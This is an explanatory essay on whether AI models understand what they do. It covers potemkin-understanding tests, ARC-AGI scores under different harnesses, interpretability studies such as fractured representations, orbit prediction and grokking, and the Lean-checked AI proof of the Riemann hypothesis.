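A more general test produced worse results. After answering a benchmark question correctly, a model had to write five related questions, answer them and grade its own answers, along with answers it had deliberately made slightly wrong. About 31% of the grades were wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound on potemkins, since a model that repeats its mistake when grading will mark the answer as correct. But the rate also includes careless slips in answering or grading, so it is a lower bound on errors of every kind, including some that have little to do with the concept.

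The most serious criticism is that people show such gaps too. The physics students who could recite Newton's third law but still thought the truck pushed harder than the car had passed a keystone consisting of one definition. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give their tasks to a comparison group of people. They say only that, judging by examples, the models' failures are ones a person who understood the concept would not make. Some of the labels are also open to dispute. For psychological biases, behavioural scientists decided which biases appeared in 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

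The researchers anticipated part of this criticism. In a further analysis, they credited a model with passing the keystone only if it both defined the concept and judged several examples correctly. This helped only modestly. But they then counted the concept as understood only if the model answered ten more questions correctly, and a model that is right 95% of the time answers all ten correctly only 60% of the time.

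So these models could often define a concept that they couldn't reliably use. This gap was probably larger than it is in people, at least for rhyme schemes, but that is still a guess.

### Rules that models state but don't follow

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, describes the same pattern in arithmetic and logic, where models often stated the correct principle but failed to apply it reliably. The title reverses Dennett's "competence without comprehension". Whether these models understand the principle depends on one's account of understanding. Zhang credits them with comprehension because they can state the principle, whereas Mancoridis and colleagues call a correct statement without correct use an illusion of understanding. On Hills's account, which requires both explaining and applying, such a model has only some of the necessary abilities.

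Zhang's explanation goes further than the finding. Since the models evidently had the relevant knowledge, Zhang concludes that they failed in carrying out the computation. Zhang calls this a "split-brain syndrome", in which the part of a network's processing that handles instructions is separate from the part that carries them out, and attributes it to the architecture of language models. If that is right, more training of the same kind would not close the gap between what the models know and what they can carry out.

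An architectural limit should show up in later models with the same architecture. But the models in both papers date from 2025 or before, so their error rates may not apply to the models of late 2026. Newer evidence comes from a series of puzzles designed to defeat memorisation.

### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns one grid into the other. For example, the rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Because every puzzle has its own rule, knowing the answers to old ones should help little.

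Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), said that scores took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but not on the test puzzles.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, was already preparing a successor. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) announced ARC-AGI-2, a test in the same format that was easy for people but harder for AI. By December 2025, according to ARC Prize, the best commercial model scored 37.6% on it, and a system that the company Poetiq had built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54%. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November 2026.

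Much of the progress in 2025 came from what *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls refinement loops. A system searches for a program that solves the puzzle by proposing one, checking it against the puzzle's solved examples, and revising it based on the result. The report concludes that the reasoning of the leading models was still limited by what their training had covered. The Decoder is harsher, and says AI companies were tuning their systems to do well on these puzzles.

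### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 simple games. The player sees a grid and can take a few actions, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels can depend on something the player should have learned earlier. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so a model that finishes a game after many unnecessary actions scores lower. Only some of the games are public, and the official scores come from games that ARC Prize keeps private.

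The human data came from members of the general public in San Francisco. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, they had one attempt at each game and received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. ARC Prize often says people can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all.

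The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at ARC-AGI-3's launch. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May, shows what was going wrong. ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded games, using AI to compare each model's reasoning with a correct strategy, and a person checked the findings.

The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had noticed by its sixth move that one button rotated a bucket and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target pattern. The models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and played as if they were those games.

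Opus 4.7 even won a level using the false theory that clicking teleported its character, because the level happened to be forgiving enough for this to work. It kept the theory on the next level, where it had to push objects and match shapes, and never recovered. GPT-5.5 tended to have the opposite problem. In one game, it described a mirror effect correctly but went on considering other ideas instead of building a plan around it. This resembles the behavior of Zhang's models, which stated the right principle but didn't act on it.

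The scores then rose very fast. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's results page, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a report on the competition's results in December.

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard setup | Provider's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
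| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

### What a model can do and what a test lets it show

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines the two setups, which run the same model with different software. The standard setup carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The provider's setup, called a Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and summarises the history when it gets too long.

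OpenAI had drawn attention to the difference in July. Its employees were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could hardly play these games when it had helped to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the poor play to the official software, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record once the total passed 175,000 characters. After each move, the model had to work out the game again from a list of moves and a few short notes.

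When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. (The official 7.8% comes from the hidden games, so it isn't the starting point of this comparison.)

A model can fail a test because it lacks an ability or because the conditions prevent it from showing one. One way to tell which is to check whether better conditions give the model information about the task. If a tester tells the model which button rotates the bucket, a higher score proves little about its ability. But a model that keeps its own reasoning gets no new information about the game beyond what it had already worked out, so the additional 25 points must reflect an ability that GPT-5.6 Sol already had.

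This also casts some doubt on ARC Prize's diagnosis in May. A model that loses its reasoning after every move might well name the right idea and then fail to follow it up, as GPT-5.5 did. Lost memory is a less convincing explanation for Opus 4.7's mistaken theory about teleporting, because the model held on to that theory.

But memory doesn't account for most of the record. Even with both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored below the average human tester, whose score OpenAI estimates at 48%. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard setup, under which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including The Next Web's own, had compared the 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which mixes the two setups.

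Astra's results at different settings fit OpenAI's explanation. With the standard setup, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum, presumably because a player that has to work out the game again each time benefits from thinking hard. With the provider's setup, effort made little difference. Astra scored at least 98.4% at every level from medium upwards, and The Next Web reports 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. Keeping the reasoning also cost less, about $19,000 for the best run compared with $26,000.

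In July, ARC Prize defended its standard setup by saying that it treats every company's models alike, The Decoder reported. That is a good reason to use it for ranking models, but the provider's setup is fairer for comparing models with people, because the people in San Francisco kept their memories between moves. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both setups.

Other software is harder to judge. The Next Web mentions that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level when it used a setup from Nvidia. If such software contains its own methods for exploring or planning, the people who wrote it deserve some of the credit. But an overseer needs to assess the combined system, and someone who had judged Opus 5 by its 30.2% would have badly underestimated what it could do with Nvidia's setup.

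### Two readings of the record

The gap seems to have been temporary. Models took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, but only about six months to go from under 1% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, with games they had not seen. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

How Astra played matters as much as its score. ARC Prize reports that it turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the game's state and plan its moves. This is close to what the models in May had failed to do. Claude Opus 5 had already shown signs of it in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections.

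Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, accepts that this is a real advance. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says he feels vindicated because an OpenAI system now builds explicit symbolic models of the world, as he had long said AI should. He adds that nobody outside the company knows much about how the system works or how robust the ability is. Astra refutes Zhang's claim about architecture only if it overcame the supposed limit with the same kind of network, and OpenAI may have changed the design.

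The sceptical reading is that developers found ways to pass each test without closing the underlying gap. The best evidence for this is that scores fell whenever the format changed. In July, GPT-5.6 had scores of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 96.5%, 81.7% and 2.6% on the same three tests. If success on the grid puzzles in the first two tests had reflected a general ability to discover unfamiliar rules, we would expect more of it to carry over to the games in the third. The standard setup may explain some of the fall but, judging by OpenAI's experiment, not all of it.

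On this reading, the models' skills extend about as far as their training data, and developers extend that range after each new test appears. KataGo's developer did much the same with rings. The conclusion about coverage in *ARC Prize 2025* would also give the reason that a principled gap requires, because it implies that this kind of training produces skill only near the examples it includes.

Lucky wins with false theories, like Opus 4.7's, can't explain the latest scores. A false theory may get a player through one easy level, but it tends to fail on the next, and Astra cleared almost all the levels, usually in fewer actions than the median human tester. Within these games, it is hard to see what the human testers understood that Astra didn't. A sceptic now has to argue that the gap in understanding lies in tasks less like these games.

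There may well be tasks that show a gap in understanding between AI and people. ARC Prize says that its games are closed-ended and deterministic (the same action in the same situation always has the same effect), and it does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that had nearly perfect scores on the games. But an employee needs many things besides understanding, such as patience with dull details, so this is only weak evidence of an understanding gap.

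A competition entry for ARC-AGI-3 provides evidence for both sides. The system, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), runs on an open model without internet access. It tries a few actions at a time to test a hypothesis about a game's rules, and keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas. It scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 without training on the test games, so it must have learned their rules while playing. But Frieder attributes the result to many design choices aimed at ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, and for each test, one of the submitted entries used a model with additional reinforcement learning.

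How ARC Prize chooses its tests also complicates both readings. The organization looks for tasks that people find easy and current AI finds hard, so every new test starts with a gap between people and AI, even if such tasks are becoming very rare. The starting scores are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. The number of test ideas the designers discarded because models could already do them would be more informative.

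### What result would tell them apart

The most direct experiment would use models finished before the testers revealed the format of a new test. The testers would let the models keep their reasoning, and would give the same tasks to members of the public trying them for the first time. If the models did about as well as people from the start, and did so again when the format changed, the sceptical reading would be very hard to defend. If they started near zero each time and caught up only after developers had seen the format and trained for it, the results would favour a principled gap.

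Testers could also change the rules partway through a game. Suppose a button has rotated the bucket for five levels and on the sixth begins to flip it over. A player who understands the game should notice, revise that one rule and keep the rest. Counting the extra actions that people and models need would show which adapts better. It would also help to ask players before each level what an untried action would do, because a player with a false theory can win the level but will often predict wrongly.

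Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, after the release of GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and the first Gemini 4 models. The test focuses on what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. Most people rarely invent anything either, so a low score for AI would be evidence of an understanding gap only if people who took the same test did better.

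## What is found inside trained networks

The faulty adding program that lost some of its carries got nearly every random problem right, but a larger test would have exposed the fault. An experiment with pictures shows that even thorough testing can't always reveal how a system works.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. Each picture came from a small neural network that took in a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and output a colour for that point. Visitors saw 15 pictures and chose the ones they liked, and the site then produced variations on the networks behind them. After many generations, one line of pictures led to a picture of a skull.

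Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, rebuilt the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a copy new random weights and trained it conventionally, by reducing its error, until it drew practically the same skull. The only inputs these networks accept are points in the picture, so the picture shows everything each network does. Even exhaustive testing of their answers would therefore reveal almost no difference between them.

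The researchers then drew a picture of what each simulated neuron responded to. In the bred network, the left and right halves mirror each other from an early layer on, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the halves don't match until the final layer, and many neurons show irregular patches that look nothing like a skull. Changing one weight in the bred network could widen the mouth or make the skull wink, but in the trained network it distorted the whole face.

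Kumar and colleagues call what they found in the trained network a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate mechanisms handle what should be one idea, such as the shape shared by both sides of a face. It is entangled because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with one another. They hypothesize that conventional training tends to produce such representations in large models too, and that more data and larger networks may not fix this.

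They suspect that the order of learning is partly responsible. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a skull, so later features built on that symmetry. Conventional training instead fitted the network to the finished picture from the start. Similarly, a language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, and may develop makeshift arithmetic that it uses only for calculus.

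The researchers tested whether the trained network looked disorderly only because they had examined single neurons, when its real features might be combinations of neurons. They recombined the neurons' activity and changed many weights at once in random directions, and the contrast with the bred network remained.

The trained network draws the skull correctly, so an overseer who understood symmetry better would have no mistake to catch. The difference would matter if someone trained the network further, for example to draw a new face. Language models are more likely to make mistakes, because their training can't cover every input, and a fractured mechanism may fail on the kinds of input it rarely covered. Kumar and colleagues mention that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sort of sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand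 with an extra thumb but not an ape's. Each example is based on only about three attempts, and GPT-4 no longer made GPT-3's mistake. Either GPT-4 had acquired a single way of adding or its separate ways covered more cases, and we can't tell which from its answers.

### Planets without gravity

If a network's inner workings matter most when it has to learn something new, researchers can investigate them by giving it a new task to learn. Vafa, Chang and colleagues did this with planetary motion in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025).

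In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Newton's law also applies to many problems about which the ellipses say nothing. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that had learned to predict orbits would get as far as Newton. They proceeded as follows:

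1. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals.
2. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next positions. This one had 109 million weights. Its predictions were excellent even for solar systems it had not seen. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had stayed where it was.
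3. They fine-tuned the network, which means that they trained it a little further on a new task. It now had to output the force on a planet. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points.
4. They compared its answers at the other points with the true forces.
5. They repeated the exercise with 10,000 simulated solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's answers.

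The forces were badly wrong. The researchers ran the formula search on five samples and got five different laws, none of them Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three didn't involve distance. As a check, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method that relies on the two most similar known cases. The search then found Newton's law in all five samples.

This comparison is a little unfair to the network. A planet's path around a much heavier sun reveals almost nothing about the planet's mass, because a heavier planet is pulled more strongly but is also harder to move. Even Newton could not have worked out the force from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two known forces from every test system in the training examples. Their test on our solar system avoids the problem, because they rescaled each planet's forces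 to a maximum of 1, which removes the effect of its mass. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths do reveal both masses, and the formula was still wrong.

They gave a smaller version of the task to three language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's path and the size of the force at ten points, and had to predict the force at the remaining points. Most of the results were poor, although these models could surely have stated Newton's law. But the prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces, so the models may have failed to recognise the problem rather than to apply the law.

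### A shorter memory

In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had set up their network, and changed three things about that setup.

One difference was how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and given every bin its own random code, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates themselves.

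But with plain coordinates, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. So they also added random noise to the training positions, which trained the network to recover from its own errors. The predictions became accurate, but the network still had not learned Newton's law.

The decisive change was to the *context*, the number of past positions the network can use. Over a short time *h*, a planet moves approximately according to

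*r*(*t* + *h*) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − *h*) + *a*(*t*)*h*²,

where *r* is now the planet's position and *a* its acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet's latest movement in a straight line. A network that sees only the last two positions must therefore supply the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees a hundred positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

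Liu and colleagues used *linear probes* to find out what each network had learned. A probe tests whether some weighted sum of the neurons' activity reproduces a given quantity, such as the force. The table gives the share of the variation in each quantity that the best probe captured.

| Positions the network could see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

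So the network with the short context had learned something close to Newton's laws, and the one with the long context something close to Kepler's. The long context also gave better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the fine-tuning test, so their probes show that the force is present in the network's activity, but not that the network would use it when learning a new task. All their simulated suns had the same mass, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. They also chose a context of two because they knew that Newton's law needs no more than that, and researchers wouldn't have that knowledge in a field whose laws are still unknown.

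Even so, the two experiments together suggest that the gap came from the training set-up, not from a limit of transformers. More training of the original kind might never have closed it, because a long context improves predictions, and developers who select for accurate predictions will choose a long context. The gap may therefore follow from one training method and be absent under another, so an overseer could rely on it only until a developer changed the method.

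Kepler's description is compact and correct for a planet circling a sun. It fails only when conditions change, for instance when a passing star disturbs the orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network working with forces would handle unfamiliar cases better.

### From memorized answers to a general method

Researchers have also watched a network's method change during training. Beckmann and Queloz describe a 2023 experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. The experiment used 113 instead of 12, so 55 + 71 was 13. The network learned from some of the 12,769 (113²) possible sums, and the researchers kept the rest for testing.

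The network soon got all its training sums right but did badly on sums it hadn't been trained on, as if it had memorized the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its score on the untrained sums jumped to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is called *grokking*. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

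Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that the network had found. It treats each number as a turn around a circle, so that adding two numbers means making one turn after the other. Going past the starting point takes care of the wrap-around. The network calculates the combined turn with a formula from school trigonometry, cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and its partner for sines. It then gives each possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* the score

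cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113),

where *k* is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go around the circle. The correct answer always scores 1, the maximum.

The network needs more than one circle because a wrong answer can score almost as high as the correct one on a single circle. When *k* is 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. When *k* is 40, that answer scores −0.61, but an answer that is off by 17 scores 0.99. The answer that is off by 17 scores 0.59 when *k* is 1. The network adds the scores from five circles, and only the correct answer scores high on all five.

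The researchers switched off different parts of the network at various stages of training and found that the general method had formed before the test score jumped. The jump came as *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights that favours simpler solutions, removed the network's memorized answers. For much of the training, the test score therefore did not reflect an important change inside the network.

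The network did replace memorized cases with a general rule, which counts against a gap in principle. However, modular addition is an unusually favourable case because it has one exact rule and few enough sums to list. Beckmann and Queloz also point out that the network's method is fixed once training ends. They call this *crystallized* understanding, and they call the ability to work out a new rule on the spot *fluid* understanding. They cite the ARC puzzles as evidence that language models are much weaker at the fluid kind. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have since made that contrast harder to maintain.

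### Rewarding order

Kumar and colleagues had doubted that conventional training would lead to orderly networks. In November 2026, two of them were among the researchers who proposed a remedy. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a second network, a *unified factored organizer*, which compresses the first network's activity into as few as two numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. The first network trains to minimise

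error on the task + *λ* × error of the reconstruction,

where *λ* sets how much the reconstruction counts. Irregular activity is hard to compress, so the first network has to become more regular. The organizer learns only from the activity that it already reconstructs best, because otherwise it might adapt to the disorder instead of discouraging it.

The researchers tried this on a butterfly from Picbreeder. In the successful runs, the neurons' patterns were much more symmetrical than after conventional training, although the network drew the butterfly's small body slightly less well. Other runs, which started from different random weights, were less orderly.

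They also measured how long a transformer took to grok division on a 97-hour clock. With weight decay alone, the median run took 98,000 training steps. Four versions of the organizer reduced this to between 8,000 and 48,000. Part of the benefit may come from just passing the activity through a bottleneck, because two versions with random, untrained organizers still needed only 33,000 and 41,000 steps. Training two networks also takes more computation per step.

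If the method works for large models, developers can use it to correct fractured representations. Sheppard and colleagues have tested it only on small networks. Its fastest version needs a fixed place for every possible input, which would be impossible for ordinary language.

### Arithmetic by partial rules

Language models' method for ordinary addition looks much less tidy than the network's method for clock arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, conclude that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", or many partial rules. They classified individual neurons by the rules each seemed to follow. For example, one neuron makes the answers 5, 05 and 005 more likely, and they list it under two rules, one for a digit pattern and one for results from 4 to 6.

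Beckmann and Queloz describe how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum at about 92, while another determines that it ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. If the estimate had been 89, these two pathways alone would have given 85, an error of ten. Another pathway, which gives the last two digits as 95, guards against this error.

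Such a system has more in common with a general method than the word "heuristics" suggests, though it is neither a single general method nor a table of answers. The rule for the last digit is exact for any two whole numbers, and children learning column addition also start with the last digit. The network that learned modular addition also combined several signals, none of which was sufficient alone. The rules that apply only to certain ranges or patterns are the weak point, because nothing guarantees that they cover every case.

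These studies are consistent with a principled gap but don't establish one, because they describe particular models at one point in their development rather than a trend as models grow.

### Concepts, states of the world and principles

Beckmann and Queloz's three levels help to sort these results, because a network may do well at one level and badly at another.

| Level | Evidence for understanding | Evidence of its limits |
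|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Claude 3 Sonnet's single feature for the Golden Gate Bridge | GPT-4o's trouble with an extra thumb on an ape |
| States of the world | A record of the board in a network that predicts Othello moves | The orbit network's failure to use masses and velocities |
| Principles | The circle method for modular addition; forces in the orbit network with a short context | Five false laws of gravity; addition by partial rules |

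The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a pattern of activity that appears when Claude 3 Sonnet processes a photograph of the bridge or a description of it in any of several languages. Researchers at Anthropic showed that the feature affects what the model does. When they fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

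The evidence about states of the world comes mainly from Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. Researchers trained a network on lists of moves without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes could still read the state of almost every square from the network's activity, once the researchers looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. When the researchers changed the network's record of a disc, the network proposed moves that were legal only on the altered board.

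Vafa and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about Othello. Their networks chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. But when the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often had discs of the wrong colour while allowing exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The networks had apparently kept as much of the board as they needed to choose the next move. Learning to predict moves still helped with other tasks. For example, a transformer trained this way could then learn to tell which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch.

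These findings are compatible, because a network can use an internal board to choose moves without relying on it for everything else. Even the board seems to come from partial rules, one of which updates three particular squares if a player has just moved to A4 and two nearby squares are occupied. A network therefore doesn't have to master one level before reaching the next, or have a principle behind everything it represents.

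Finding a general mechanism in a model doesn't show that the model relies on it. Beckmann and Queloz call language models a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel, with little central control. For instance, researchers found a mechanism that correctly handles the logical form of an argument, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can outweigh it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument if the premises are absurd. People make this mistake too, though Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at overriding their shortcuts and looking for a few principles that explain a lot.

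For an overseer, this means that a sound mechanism inside a model is no guarantee of sound answers.

### How far the results carry over

Small networks are useful because researchers know the true rule and can examine the whole system. A transformer trained on modular addition went from memorized cases to a general method, and a network with disorderly workings produced a nearly perfect skull. These results show that both are possible, but not how often either happens in a model trained on a large part of the internet.

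Some of the same structures appear in larger models. Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks how close it is to the end of a line with a geometric method that involves rotation, similar to the one for modular addition. Larger language models trained on Othello also develop internal representations of the board. Researchers have also separated the weights that matter for many inputs from those that matter for only a few. Removing the second group greatly reduced a model's ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but largely preserved its logical reasoning. So at least some of the model's reasoning does not depend on memorized material.

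We don't know how much of a frontier model works this way. Claude 3 Sonnet and the Claude 3.5 models date from 2024, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. The orbit networks learned only from positions, whereas a frontier model is trained on many textbooks that state Newton's law and then trained further by reinforcement learning. Any difficulty it had would be in applying the law rather than discovering it.

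Evidence from newer models is again mostly about behaviour. Sheppard and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well when the wording changed but the meaning stayed the same. A unified mechanism should be less sensitive to wording, but the drop could have other causes. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may have orderly representations of topics their training covers well and fractured representations of topics with little data.

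If so, human experts would have the greatest advantage at the edge of what people know, where models have little text to learn from. Kumar and colleagues also expected models with fractured representations to be clumsy with new material at that edge. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture is hard to reconcile with a strong version of that prediction, unless such a model can succeed by making many attempts and checking each one.

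## Mathematics in 2026: theorems proved before people understood them

Mathematicians can judge AI's attempts at unsolved problems better than most other experts can, because a proof is right or wrong whoever found it. In November 2026, an AI helped answer the most famous open question in mathematics, but in a form that nobody could read.

Bernhard Riemann had raised the question in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers *s* greater than 1 is

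ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

A standard technique extends the function to other numbers, including complex ones, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many less obvious points. The *Riemann hypothesis* is that the real part of every less obvious zero is exactly 1/2. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), the hypothesis gives the tightest possible limit on how far the count of prime numbers can be from its expected value. Few mathematicians doubted it. Computers had confirmed it for the first 12 trillion zeros (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*), but checking individual zeros could not prove it for all of them.

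On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and of its generalization to a family of related functions, that he had found with the company's model Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. He did not publish a paper, which he said in the note would run to more than 250,000 unreadable pages. Three days later he called that figure a joke and put the length at 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). He added that he had made the code long for fun, since he couldn't produce anything readable anyway.

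People confirmed the proof within a day, though none of them had read its 17 million lines. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, with nearly 300,000 theorems. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement.

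### How a small program can check a huge proof

A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that checking each one takes no insight. For example, suppose S(*x*) means the number after *x*, and two rules define addition:

*x* + 0 = *x*
*x* + S(*y*) = S(*x* + *y*)

The proof that 2 + 1 = 3 starts by writing 1 as S(0). The second rule turns 2 + S(0) into S(2 + 0), and the first rule turns that into S(2), which is 3. A program can check this by comparing each step with the rules. This requires no understanding of numbers, and later steps in a long proof are no harder to check than early ones.

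Lean checks proofs with a small program called the *kernel*. A sound kernel rejects any step that breaks the rules, even if the proof's author was careless or dishonest, so it can verify a proof that no person has followed.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who runs the blog Xena, set out the questions to ask about such a proof in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities used them as four criteria:

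1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the theorem.
2. The code compiles, which means that Lean can process all of it without errors.
3. The theorem that the code proves is the one in that statement.
4. Proof checkers accept the proof.

Dozens of people compiled the Riemann code. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that this took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proved was identical to Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted an exported copy of the proof, which could not run any malicious code hidden in the original.

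It is also essential to check the axioms, the assumptions that a proof may use without proving them. An author who could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could prove it in one line. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein found that Alpöge's theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

### What people still have to check

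Programs can handle the last three criteria, but the first requires someone who understands the subject. Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. A careless translation into Lean lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. The translated statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Klowden and Tao point out that an AI given this version could produce a valid formal proof that Fermat's Last Theorem is wrong.

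For the Riemann hypothesis, the part that people need to read is the statements, which take twenty-odd lines in total. The statement about the zeta function was already in Mathlib, where experts had reviewed it. Alpöge wrote the statements about the related functions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines them all clause by clause. In two places, the statements require a quantity to be strictly greater than zero. If either condition also allowed zero, it would include genuine zeros that don't lie on the critical line, and the statement would be false.

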